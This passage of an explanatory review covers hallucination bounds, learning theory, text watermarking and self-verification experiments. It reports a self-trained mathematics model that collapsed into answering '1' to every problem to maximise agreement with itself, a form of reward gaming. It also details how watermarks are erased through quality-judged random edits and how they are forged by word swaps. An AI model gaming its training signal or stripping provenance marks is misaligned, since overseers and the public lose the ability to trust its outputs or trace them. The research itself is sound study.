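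- err_iiv is the model's error rate on the question "Is it valid?" Half of the test strings are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are random picks from E, all equally likely. The model approves a string if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|.
- δ measures calibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes strings that it would approve and how often those strings occur in the training distribution.

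The factor of two comes from adding up two kinds of mistake. If the checker wrongly approves 10% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the valid text, its error rate is 10%. The model gives each approved error a probability above 1/|E|, so these errors make up more than 10% of its output. Strings that the checker rejects make up about another 10% of the output, give or take δ, because they make up 10% of the source. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones add up to at most |V|/|E|, and the rest are errors. In total, errors make up about 20% of the model's output, twice the checker's error rate.

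Training on log loss tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling the probabilities of the strings it would accept.

Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. The share of items seen exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. So about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people the model has never read about, and it has no information about which of the 365 dates is right for them. As a checker, it can't distinguish the true date from a random false one, so it is wrong about half the time on that 20%. This makes err_iiv about 10%, and doubling it gives an err of about 20%.

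The correction |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, because each person has two valid responses (the true date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. The full theorem also subtracts an allowance for chance in the training sample, about 1.5 percentage points for 100 million training examples. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method with an error rate of about 20%, so the bound could not be much higher.

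The checker does better here because it guesses between two options instead of 365, though it knows no more about the strangers than the model does. When each question has C possible answers and exactly one is right, Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate in answering is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the error rate of the best checker of this kind. This factor is almost 2 with 365 possible answers, but only 1 for yes-or-no questions, where the theorem does not guarantee the checker any advantage.

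*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives an earlier version of the bound, which covers arbitrary facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich where last Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about facts that appear many times in its training text, or about facts that follow a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523. They point out that references to published articles usually appear many times, so invented references need a different explanation, such as the model being too small to store every real one.

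The bound applies only to calibrated models, so a model can also avoid it by being uncalibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that never makes an error because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know". But giving up calibration isn't enough by itself. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that the error rate depends on how often a model produces statements that were not in its training data. Suppose one in 1,000 of the unseen statements is true and the model has no way of telling which. If 30% of its output is new, on average almost 30% of its output is false. More training data doesn't help as long as the model keeps producing new statements at that rate and true ones stay rare among them.

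### Where the assumptions differ

Das and Srivastava's result appears to conflict with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's because the two differ in whether the examples carry information about what the learner hasn't seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner produces only new strings and eventually makes no mistakes. It has a countable list of candidates, and each example can rule some out. But even a million people's birthdays give a model no information about the next person's.

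Birthdays don't fit into a countable list either, because an endless supply of people allows uncountably many ways to assign the dates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem therefore doesn't apply. An adversary could make up the answers along the way. Whenever a learner that follows a fixed rule guesses a birthday, the adversary reveals a different date, so the learner never gets a new birthday right. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that such hopeless collections exist, and that on others a learner can hold its error rate down to any chosen level but no lower.

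The number of falsehoods for each truth also matters. If every number from 1 to 1,000 except one is a true answer, a model that names all 1,000 with equal probability is wrong only once in 1,000 times. But it is useless as a checker, because it gives every number the same probability and so has to approve all of them or reject all of them. It scores 50% on Kalai and colleagues' test, where half the items are the missing number. This doesn't contradict their bound, which falls far below zero here because the ratio of true to false answers, |V|/|E|, is 999. Producing true answers is easy and checking them is hard when nearly every plausible answer is true. The reverse holds for birthdays, where there are 364 false dates for every true one.

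Many factual questions, such as when someone's birthday is, have far more wrong answers than right ones. This gives checking an answer an advantage over producing one, at least when the wrong answers are no more convincing than one picked at random. Whether models actually check answers better than they produce them has to be measured.

The theorems also define success differently. Karbasi and colleagues' checker fails if it misses even one false statement among infinitely many, whereas Kalai and colleagues measure their checker's average accuracy on individual strings.

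In the theorems of Kleinberg and Mullainathan and of Karbasi and colleagues, the obstacle is the data, which contains no labelled errors. The theorems put no restriction on how the learner learns, so they don't support the claim that the imitation objective itself is to blame. A developer could train a model by ordinary next-token prediction on statements that each end with the word "true" or "false". That would still be imitation, but the model would have negative examples.

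Ordinary training text doesn't consist only of positive examples. Not every statement is labelled, but the text includes fact-checks, corrections and marked homework. A model that can use these has an advantage over the checker in the impossibility theorem.

### When some of the examples are false

So far every example has been true, which isn't the case for text from the web. In a version of the number game, even one false example can make the set impossible to identify. Suppose the learner knows that exactly one number is missing. If every example is true, it can identify the set by always guessing that the missing number is the smallest one it hasn't seen, which will eventually be right. But if one example may be false, the adversary can show every number, including the missing one, so the learner can't tell which number is missing.

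Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, found that a different kind of example lets a learner succeed even when some examples are false. Their learner sees pairs of items, one valid and one invalid, without being told which is which. If exactly one number is invalid, every correct pair contains it, so the learner can tell from {7, 12} and {7, 40} that the number is 7. The learner can also tolerate any finite number of false pairs by counting how many pairs each number is absent from. The invalid number is absent only from false pairs, so it eventually has the lowest count.

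Pairs can also be worse than plain examples. If the valid set is either the even numbers or the odd numbers, one true example shows which it is. The pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on never do, because every pair fits both sets. RLHF comparisons differ from these pairs because the rater picks one answer as better, and because there is no guarantee that one answer is right and the other wrong. So Li and colleagues' results don't apply directly to RLHF.

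False examples disrupt producing valid strings less than they disrupt identifying the set. For a countable list of candidate sets, a learner can still learn to produce valid strings despite any finite number of false examples. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) studies learners that must succeed by a deadline that doesn't depend on the order of the examples. For some uncountable collections, a single false example makes this impossible. Allowing two or a hundred false examples rules out no more collections than allowing one.

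But the false share of web text doesn't shrink to zero as the text grows. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that learners can succeed for every countable list of candidates only if the fraction of bad examples does shrink to zero. Suppose there are ten candidates for the valid set, each containing all the whole numbers except those that end in one particular digit. If 10% of the examples may be false, the adversary can count 1, 2, 3 and so on, because that sequence is 90% valid whichever digit is excluded. Any number the learner names might then be invalid, because its last digit could be the excluded one. The best the learner can do is use all ten last digits equally often, which gives an error rate of 10%.

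This is the same rate as in the examples, and a perfect imitator would have it too. No checker could find the bad digit from this sequence either, but one reliable label would be enough for both.

Mehrotra and colleagues also find that covering a substantial share of the target is more fragile than merely producing valid strings. Even very sparse errors can make such coverage impossible if they never stop. It becomes possible if the examples arrive roughly from easy to hard and the fraction of bad ones shrinks to zero. They suggest this may partly explain why it helps to train language models on easier material first.

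*Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) drops the assumption that the data matches any candidate. The learner sees random samples from an arbitrary distribution, and a string counts as valid if that distribution could produce it. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju call all other strings "statistically invisible", because a candidate set that contains all the data fits just as well if it also contains many invalid strings. For any method of producing new strings, there is a distribution on which it fails almost every time, for infinitely many sample sizes. A learner needs some assumption that connects what it has seen with what it hasn't, and the examples can't supply one.

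### From infinite time to real training

No adversary arranges the text of the web, but Kalavasis and colleagues got essentially the same division when they replaced the adversary with random samples. If a list allows identification, the chance of a wrong guess falls almost exponentially as the sample grows; otherwise, no method can guarantee that it falls to zero. The chance of producing an invalid string falls exponentially for every countable list, though how soon the fall begins depends on the distribution.

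A more serious problem, particularly for the positive result about producing valid strings, is that there is no limit on how many examples the learner may need. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that if the list of candidate sets is finite, the learner can always produce valid strings after a fixed number of examples. No fixed number is enough for identification, even with a finite list. For example, if the valid set is either all strings or all even-length strings, a learner that has seen only even-length strings can't tell which it is, however many it has seen, but it can produce valid strings from the start by sticking to even lengths.

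But the fixed number can be enormous. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Language Generation in the Limit*, calculated it for sets of strings that a simple machine can recognise by reading one letter at a time and keeping track of a fixed number of internal states. For four such sets, with ten states each and a two-letter alphabet, their general guarantee requires 2^10,000 examples, a number with more than 3,000 digits. They also constructed lists for which the number of examples needed does grow at about this rate.

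The obstacle is the overlap between candidate sets. If two sets share only a million strings, an adversary can show the learner all of those first, and any new string the learner then produces will be invalid for at least one of the sets. For context-free grammars, a richer kind of rule system that allows nesting, Arenas and colleagues prove that no program can calculate a sufficient number of examples, even for two sets. Their proof builds two grammars from any given computer program so that the running time of the program can be worked out from the size of the overlap. A general method for bounding the overlap would therefore decide whether any given program ever stops, which is known to be impossible.

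These are worst cases, and human language may be much easier to learn. Still, the theorem that a learner can always produce valid strings in the limit doesn't explain why real models can do so with the text they have. The learner in the theorem also keeps every example it has seen. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) points out that neither people nor current machine learning systems do this.

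The impossibility result for checking also has limits. It shows that no checker is always right in the end, not that checkers are often wrong. In the number game, a checker that approves every number is mistaken about at most one of them. Someone who oversees a language model would usually be content to know whether its error rate is above, say, 1%. Karbasi and colleagues suggest nearly this relaxation, and leave open whether it makes checking possible. Their checker also learns only from the examples and the labels. Real checkers can run code, do a calculation or look something up, so the impossibility result applies best to a model that judges from its training text alone.

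The number of labelled errors such a model would need matters in practice, but the theorem gives no figure because it assumes that labels eventually arrive for every string. Karbasi and colleagues list the number of labels needed as an open problem, along with whether checking would still work if some of the labels were wrong, as human labels often are.

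## What watermarks can and cannot prove

The theorems on origin detection assume that the judge has only the text and some knowledge of how people and models write. A developer can change that by adding a text watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that anyone with the right secret key can test for. Unlike a detector that looks for machine-like style, a watermark detector doesn't lose evidence as models get better at imitation, because the developer adds the pattern on purpose.

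### Counting green words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a simple scheme. Each time the model is about to pick a token, the software that runs it does the following:

1. It combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The random numbers split the vocabulary, typically 50,000 tokens or more, into a green list and a red list. In the simplest case each list gets half.
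3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of green against red by e², or about 7.4.

If the model was equally likely to pick from either list before the bonus, it now picks a green token 88% of the time. But if it has just written "Barack" and the probability of "Obama" coming next was 99% before the bonus, it still picks "Obama" at least 93% of the time, even if "Obama" is red. The bonus therefore mostly affects places where several words would fit.

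To test a passage, a key-holder recreates the lists and counts the green tokens, without needing the model itself. People who don't know the lists will pick green tokens about half the time. The test measures how far the count is above that, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the passage in tokens, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary.

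For a passage of 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, the expected count of green tokens is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1. A count of 110 gives a z of 1.4, which could easily happen by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4. That requires at least 129 green tokens, a count that occurs by chance about 3 times in 100,000. When they had a model write news text with a bonus of 2, the average count was 159.5, for a z of 8.4, and the test caught 98.4% of the passages. Most of the misses were passages where the model had little choice of words, often because it was reproducing human text it had memorised.

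The false alarm rate is the scheme's main advantage. It depends on the random lists, not on assumptions about how people write, so a student with an unusual style is no more likely to be flagged than anyone else. A university that tested 100,000 human-written essays of this length would expect about three false alarms. Repetition can raise the rate, however. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an essay that repeats the name forty times gets forty green tokens from one piece of luck, so the detector should count each pair of tokens only once.

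The test needs much more text when a passage has been heavily edited. A passage with 80% green tokens reaches z = 4 after about 45 tokens, but if editing has reduced the green share to 55%, it takes about 1,600.

### Watermarks that only a key-holder can notice

The green-list scheme changes the model's probabilities, so someone without the key who collected enough output might notice that the model favours certain words after "the". Other schemes avoid this by using the randomness already involved in choosing each word.

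When a language model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, the software uses a random number to choose between them. To watermark the text, the software can compute that number from a secret key. The choices look random to anyone without the key, but someone with it can check whether the words follow the numbers. A watermark is undetectable if no one with realistic computing power can tell marked output from unmarked output without the key.

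Models already use pseudorandom numbers, which are generated from a starting value. Critics of the AUROC limit made the related point that an undetectable watermark gives the detector the equivalent of that value, which ordinary detectors lack.

Editing is a problem for such schemes because it disturbs the match between words and numbers. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes Christ and Gunn's solution, which uses a pseudorandom error-correcting code. An error-correcting code spreads a signal over many symbols so that a decoder can recover it after some of them change. A pseudorandom one also looks like noise to anyone without the key.

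A watermarked model could pass every test of origin that the general public could feasibly run, yet fail almost every time when someone with the watermark key tests its text. How well imitation lets a model pass for human therefore depends partly on whether its developer watermarks its output, as well as on how the developer trained it.

### The theorem against strong watermarks

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, and at a minimum it has to survive copying and pasting. Zhang and colleagues prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

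- **Quality is easy to judge.** The attacker can tell whether a new answer to the prompt is at least as good as the old one.
- **Small changes can preserve quality.** A small random change has a reasonable chance of leaving the answer as good as before, and a long series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

Because false alarms are rare, only a small share of the good answers to a prompt can count as watermarked. Someone who can judge quality can take a watermarked answer and make small random changes, undoing any that produce a bad answer. After enough changes, the answer is almost unrelated to the original but just as good. It has no connection to the watermark key, so the test flags it no more often than it flags a human's answer.

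If the false alarm rate is 10%, the final answer escapes detection about 90% of the time, provided the paths connect good answers at nearly every level of quality. If they do so only at the median level and above, the guarantee falls to about 45%.

The final answer doesn't have to mean the same as the original. If the prompt asked for an essay, any essay that would get the same grade will do.

Some prompts have only one good answer, such as a set of equations with a required format for the solution, so no small change to the answer preserves its quality. But as Zhang and colleagues reply, a model that can give only one answer has no room to leave a watermark. Time is a more serious difficulty. The number of changes needed depends on how quickly repeated changes make the text lose its connection to the starting point, and the theorem puts no general limit on this.

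Their experiments suggest that the time needed is sometimes manageable. They attacked three text watermarks, mostly on 200-token passages. For the green-list scheme, the average z fell from 6.24 to 1.63. That is far below the threshold of 4, but only just under 1.645, a standard threshold that allows 5% false alarms. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rated the altered passages slightly worse than the originals, at −0.09 on average. That average covers only the successful attacks, so it may make the method look slightly better than it is.

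The proof of this theorem works only if checking quality is easy, so the theorem doesn't show that concealment beats checking. Zhang and colleagues defend that assumption with the heuristic that "verification is easier than generation", and suggest that the watermarked model itself could judge quality. In their experiments, the program that proposed changes to the text was a poor writer. When it wrote 40 whole passages by itself, GPT-4 rated the watermarked model's version much better every time. The attack still preserved the text's quality because a judge rejected the bad changes.

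Anyone who cites the theorem as evidence that the ability to pass grows faster than the ability to check must therefore grant that models can check quality well. But quality isn't the same as truth. A judge who overlooks false claims would let them into the final answer, and the theorem would still hold for quality as that judge measures it.

### How much alteration a mark can survive

Zhang and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish how much of a text has to change. Francati and colleagues found an exact limit for watermarks that work like codes, and they needed no assumption about judging quality.

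A watermark made of hidden bits cannot survive the alteration of more than half of them. Suppose it has 1,000 bits and someone replaces each one with a coin flip. About 500 bits will change, and the result is a random string with no connection to the key. A detector that still flagged it would have to flag random strings in general, so it would constantly raise false alarms. If each symbol has q possible values instead of two, a random replacement matches the original with probability 1/q, so the limit is 1 − 1/q, which is 75% for four values.

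Accepting more false alarms barely helps. A detector allowed to flag half of all random strings will still miss about half of the altered watermarks, which is no better than guessing. Francati and colleagues also construct codes that survive any fraction of changes below the limit, so the limit can't be lowered.

The result applies to marks of a fixed length and changes that affect each symbol independently. It is also stated in terms of hidden bits, and the number an edit changes depends on how the scheme stores them. Francati and colleagues tested a recent image watermark and found that one routine edit changed about half the hidden bits and erased the mark, while leaving the picture looking the same.

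Removing a watermark from text usually takes more work. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a strict version of their scheme in which the model never picks a red token. If an editor who knows the lists changes 200 tokens out of 1,000, at most 400 end up red, because each token also determines the next token's list. The other 600 still give a z-score of 6.3.

### Forged marks and missing marks

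Watermarks can be forged as well as removed, so text that the model didn't write can test positive. The figure of 3 in 100,000 applies to people who write without knowing the lists. Someone with the key could deliberately choose green words and give a human-written passage a very high score. That is a good reason to keep the key secret, but then outsiders depend on the developer to run the test.

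Some forgeries don't require the key. In the 200-token passage with a z of 8.4, someone could reverse the meaning of a sentence by replacing one word. This changes the colour of at most two tokens, so z would be at least 8.1 and the test would still attribute the passage to the model. A watermark that survives more editing also allows more extensive forgeries of this kind.

Signed metadata (cryptographically signed information about a file's origin) has the opposite weakness. Altering the signed content breaks the signature, but the metadata is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) mentions that uploads, format changes and screenshots can remove it, and recommends using metadata and watermarks together.

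No one has to remove or forge a watermark if the generator never adds one. The green-list software acts while the model picks tokens, so people who run a downloaded model on their own computers can leave it out. Companies may also have commercial reasons not to use watermarks. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI dropped a plan for a text watermark after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use the chatbot less. Before the European Union's marking rules took effect, the newsletter mvidmar reported an analysis of 50 widely used AI systems in which only 38% had adequate watermarking.

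A negative test is weak evidence that a person wrote something. Suppose half of a pile of essays were machine-written and the test catches 60% of those. About 29% of the essays that pass are still machine-written. So OpenAI's public checking tool reports no conclusion about an image when it finds no mark.

### Marking in practice and in law

The most widely used watermark is SynthID, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Google introduced it for images in August 2023 and extended it to text and video in May 2024. By May 2026 it had marked over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. OpenAI added SynthID to its images that month and to audio in July, and announced in October that it was extending its marking to text in the EU. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises machine-readable marks from the start for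 Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026. Information Age reports that Claude's text mark is a version of SynthID.

The August date comes from Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format (Lewis Silkin, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply. Both dates have passed, so the duty now covers old and new systems. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. FEDIL adds that nobody has to mark content published before the rules applied, so a great deal of unmarked machine text will stay in circulation.

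A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. The European Commission (2026) judged it adequate, and 103 organisations had signed the section for providers by 18 November. The Commission names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The law firm PLMJ lists signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks among the code's methods. Providers can also log their output, a method that suits text, but logs alone don't meet the legal requirements.

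Signatories to the code have to offer a detection tool, normally free of charge. But PLMJ notes that the code reserves less reliable methods, such as watermark detection in free-form text, for specialists. The drafters evidently didn't want the public to treat a text watermark as conclusive.

### Marked text can be true or false

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of communications staff who write a press release themselves and use Claude only to tidy or translate it. The release may carry a mark even though people supplied all the content. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says the mark shows that Claude processed the text at some point, not that Claude wrote it from scratch. Someone who invents a story and types it by hand produces an unmarked document.

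A watermark is evidence of a text's origin but not of its truth. If the developer of the perfect imitator, which makes 100 false claims in every 1,000, watermarked its output, someone with the key could trace the text to the model, but the false claims would score no higher on the watermark test than the true ones. Knowing the source helps somewhat if someone has already measured how often that model is wrong, but that measurement requires verification.

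## Experiments comparing how well one model generates and verifies

Measuring how often a model is wrong requires a checker, and the easiest checker to use is often the model itself. Using the model this way helps only if it identifies correct answers more reliably than it produces them.

There is good reason to expect a model to verify answers better than it generates them. Checking a completed sudoku for repeated digits takes a minute, but filling one in can take an hour. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the same argument about long chains of deduction, where testing whether each step follows is easier than finding a whole sequence of steps that fit together.

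The argument doesn't work for isolated facts. Nothing in the sentence "Toronto beat Boston 104 to 98" shows whether it is true, so the checker has to know the score, just as someone asked for the score would.

The case that checking is easier than writing is also weaker for long arguments than it looks. The writer of a proof can avoid steps that seem doubtful, but the checker has to follow the writer's route. A checker that wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps will reject about 40% of valid 50-step proofs, and a more lenient one will miss subtle flaws. People don't even agree on what the right verdict on a poem or a eulogy would be.

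### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

Here f is the model that writes the answers and g is the model that checks them. J(f) is the average score of f's answers, which is the share that are correct if right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. The checker gives each answer a score û_g, and w turns that score into a weight, such as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". So the gap is the rise in accuracy when the checker filters the answers. If f and g are the same model, it is checking its own answers.

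Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, have the checker pick one answer instead:

Acc_gen = P(y = y*)

Acc_ver(n) = P(v(y₁, …, yₙ) = y*)

The gap compares the probability that a single attempt y matches the correct answer y* with the probability that the answer a checker v picks from n attempts does. It is positive when the second probability is larger.

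Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but when it chooses among eight of its own attempts, it chooses a correct answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random would give 40%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Filtering the model's answers could produce the same gap. If 40 of 100 answers are correct, and the model keeps 30 of those and 20 of the 60 wrong ones, then 60% of the answers it keeps are correct.

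The model still checks answers fairly poorly. When filtering, it accepts a third of the wrong answers. When picking, if the questions are equally hard and the attempts independent, at least one of the eight attempts is right 98% of the time (1 − 0.6⁸), so in 38% of cases the model picks a wrong answer although a right one is available.

A gap of zero doesn't prove that the model checks badly. If the model always gets the same 40% of questions right and the rest wrong, even a perfect checker can't raise its score.

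A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance to a perfect score and averages the results. In the example, if the questions are equally hard, the relative gap is 20/60, or one third.

Experiments differ a lot in what they count as a "verifier". Shafayat and colleagues use a majority vote. If three of eight attempts give 12 and the other five give five different numbers, the vote picks 12 without any check of the reasoning. This works only while the model's wrong answers mostly differ from one another. When the researchers trained a mathematics model to agree with its own majority answer, its accuracy on new problems roughly doubled at first. With one of the training sets, accuracy later collapsed, and the model ended up answering "1" to every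 problem, which earned it a nearly perfect score for agreement.

As in the theorem by Kalai and colleagues, "generation" in these formulas means producing correct answers, not passing for human.

### The Generative AI Paradox

The best-known evidence that models generate better than they check comes from *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023). In it, West, Lu and colleagues proposed that models trained to reproduce expert-like output can learn to produce it without a matching ability to understand it. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language models at the time, in two ways.

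In the "selective" design, each of two models wrote a response, such as a summary of a news article or the next line of a conversation, and crowd workers judged whether it was correct. The model then did the same task in multiple-choice form. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one model beat humans at writing and lost to them at choosing, and on 7 of those both models did.

When GPT-4 had to choose the correct news summary, it scored 100% if the wrong options were off topic but 19% if they were subtly wrong. Humans were accurate in both cases.

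In the "interrogative" design, the model answered questions about its own text. For instance, it wrote an article to fit a given summary and then had to pick the best summary of that article. Both models often made mistakes, and people who read the same text did better. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, but when questioned, it answered that they had sketched only one design.

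These results compare models with people, so they don't show that either model was better at generating than at checking on any common scale. A model fits the paradox if it writes as well as a person but checks worse, even if checking is still easier for it than writing. West and colleagues also assumed, without testing, that people could answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

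The crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's responses to human ones, citing length and elegance among their reasons. That preference is closer to evidence about passing than the correctness scores are.

Later models fit the pattern less consistently. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 recognises many facts it can't reliably recall. But *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8, released the same year, approves most of the flawed proofs it grades.

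### How size, task and method change the gap

Song and colleagues ran their main experiments on base models, so that later training wouldn't confuse the results. They took seven families of models, drew 128 answers to each question, and had a model check every answer once. They compared several methods of checking:

- **Multiple choice:** the model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability it gives to "Correct" is the score.
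- **Written reasoning:** the model explains its verdict, then gives a mark from 1 to 10 or a yes or no.
- **Tournament:** the model compares answers in pairs, and the winners go through to the next round.

Whether the gap is positive can depend on the verification method. Qwen-1.5 14B got 63.9% of attempts right on a set of school mathematics problems. Keeping only the answers that scored highest under multiple choice lowered its accuracy by 5.6 points, so the model tended to score its wrong answers higher than its right ones. Selecting by written yes-or-no verdicts raised accuracy by 1.8 points, and selecting by a tournament raised it by 3.2.

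The smallest models gained little or nothing from most methods. When Song and colleagues used scores out of 10, the relative gap rose from about zero in the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 15% in the largest, with one dip in between. They suggest that the relative gap grows with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

This is evidence that checking improves with more imitation, but the relative gap makes the improvement look larger than it is. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 points from checking and the 72-billion-parameter model gained 2.5. The relative gap more than doubled mainly because the larger model had fewer errors left to remove, though those errors were probably harder to spot.

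Song and colleagues also had models check each other's answers. The gap grew with the size of the checker and shrank with the size of the generator, because larger generators' errors were harder to detect. When a small model checked a large one, the gap wasn't always positive.

Checking hardly helped on trivia. The Qwen-2 models answered between 7% and 41% of questions correctly, depending on size, and using their own checks to filter their answers changed this by less than one percentage point. Several other models had negative gaps, meaning that filtering made their answers less accurate.

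Most models gained nothing from checking their own answers even on Sudoku, which should be the ideal case. Song and colleagues used 4-by-4 puzzles. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 2.1% of them, and checking didn't help. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8%, and checking raised this by 17 points, nearly tripling it. So a task can be easy to check in principle and still too hard for a particular model to check.

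Song and colleagues suspect that the training text contained many examples of people checking mathematics and very few of people checking sudoku. They offer this only as an explanation after the fact. If it is right, imitation teaches checking when people have written down enough examples of it.

The models also rated their own answers generously. When scoring them out of 10, every model gave 10 most often. Combining methods helped somewhat. In one comparison using the largest Qwen-2 model, keeping only answers that passed all three methods added 3.7 points, while no single method added more than 2.5.

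### Recognising facts before recalling them

Davidson and colleagues argue that researchers use "generation-verification gap" for at least three different things. In a computational gap, finding a solution takes more work than checking it, as with sudoku. An aesthetic gap exists when, for example, a reader can recognise great prose but can't write it. Such gaps are hard to measure because nobody has an objective score for great prose. A factual gap is between recall and recognition, as when someone can't think of a name but knows it on hearing it.

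Gaps between generating and verifying are easiest to trace for facts, because a researcher can control exactly which sentences teach a fact. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. During training, they asked the models what cures the disease, whether Hoibalbali does, and whether a wrong candidate does. They also asked the yes-or-no questions in reverse ("is this incorrect?"), so that a model that agreed with everything would do no better than chance.

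All eight models improved at checking answers before they improved at generating them. At one stage, a model could tell true statements from false ones well above chance but almost never produced the answer. With more training, generation usually caught up, although one small model, Phi-4 Mini, still had a gap between the two at the end. The training loss could fall steadily throughout, so a developer watching only the loss wouldn't have noticed the gap.

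The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. The models soon lost the ability to produce the invented facts. Their accuracy at recognising those facts fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher level, particularly in the larger models.

To change a fact, Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences to give a new answer and continued training. When asked for the answer, the models gave the new one, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. The training data contained no statement that the old answer was now wrong. This fits the theory of learning from true statements, in which a checker can't rule out answers without negative examples.

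The training data of commercial models is secret, so for GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 the researchers used the amount of public coverage of a fact as a stand-in for how much the training data covered it. They asked about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise facts with little coverage. They could recognise but not reliably recall facts with more coverage, and could do both for facts with a lot.

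For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If two friends disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model checks both claims, it will accept only the correct claim 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither.

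As with birthdays, guessing is right far more often in checking than in recall. GPT-5.4's average accuracy at checking was 84%, which is 68% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy, compared with 50% of the way for recall. So it was still better at checking, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

More reasoning didn't close the gap, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements. Models also had more trouble rejecting wrong answers that were nearly right. They were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the given chart position a week earlier or later.

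Davidson and colleagues have to explain why Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia. They suggest that the models had seen those facts often enough to recall them as well as they could recognise them. This can only be part of the explanation, since the models got most of the questions wrong.

The two studies also tested checking on different errors. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia will probably approve that answer when asked to check it.

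GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were wrong about the same stock prices more than twice as often as chance would predict. This weakens the argument for using different models to check each other, which is that a second model might not share the first one's mistake.

### Checking routes that the model can't find

A model can also learn to check solutions without learning to generate them at all. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Finding one in a large network can be extremely hard, but checking a proposed route only requires looking at each step.

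They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on pairs of routes for the same network, one valid and one invalid, with the valid one labelled as better. The model scored a route y for a network x by

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π is the probability that the model gives the route now, π_ref is the probability before this training, and β is a constant. A route therefore scores well if training has made it more likely. On new networks, the model scored the valid route higher in 99.3% of pairs. When it had to write routes itself, it never produced a valid one, even for the networks it had trained on.

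This can happen even though the model uses the same probabilities for scoring and writing, because the score depends on how much training has changed a probability, while writing depends on how large the probability is. Suppose a valid route starts with a probability of one in a billion, and training makes it ten times as likely without making any invalid route more likely. The model then ranks the valid route first every time but writes it only about once in 100 million attempts. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can be a perfect checker in this way and still almost never generate a correct answer.

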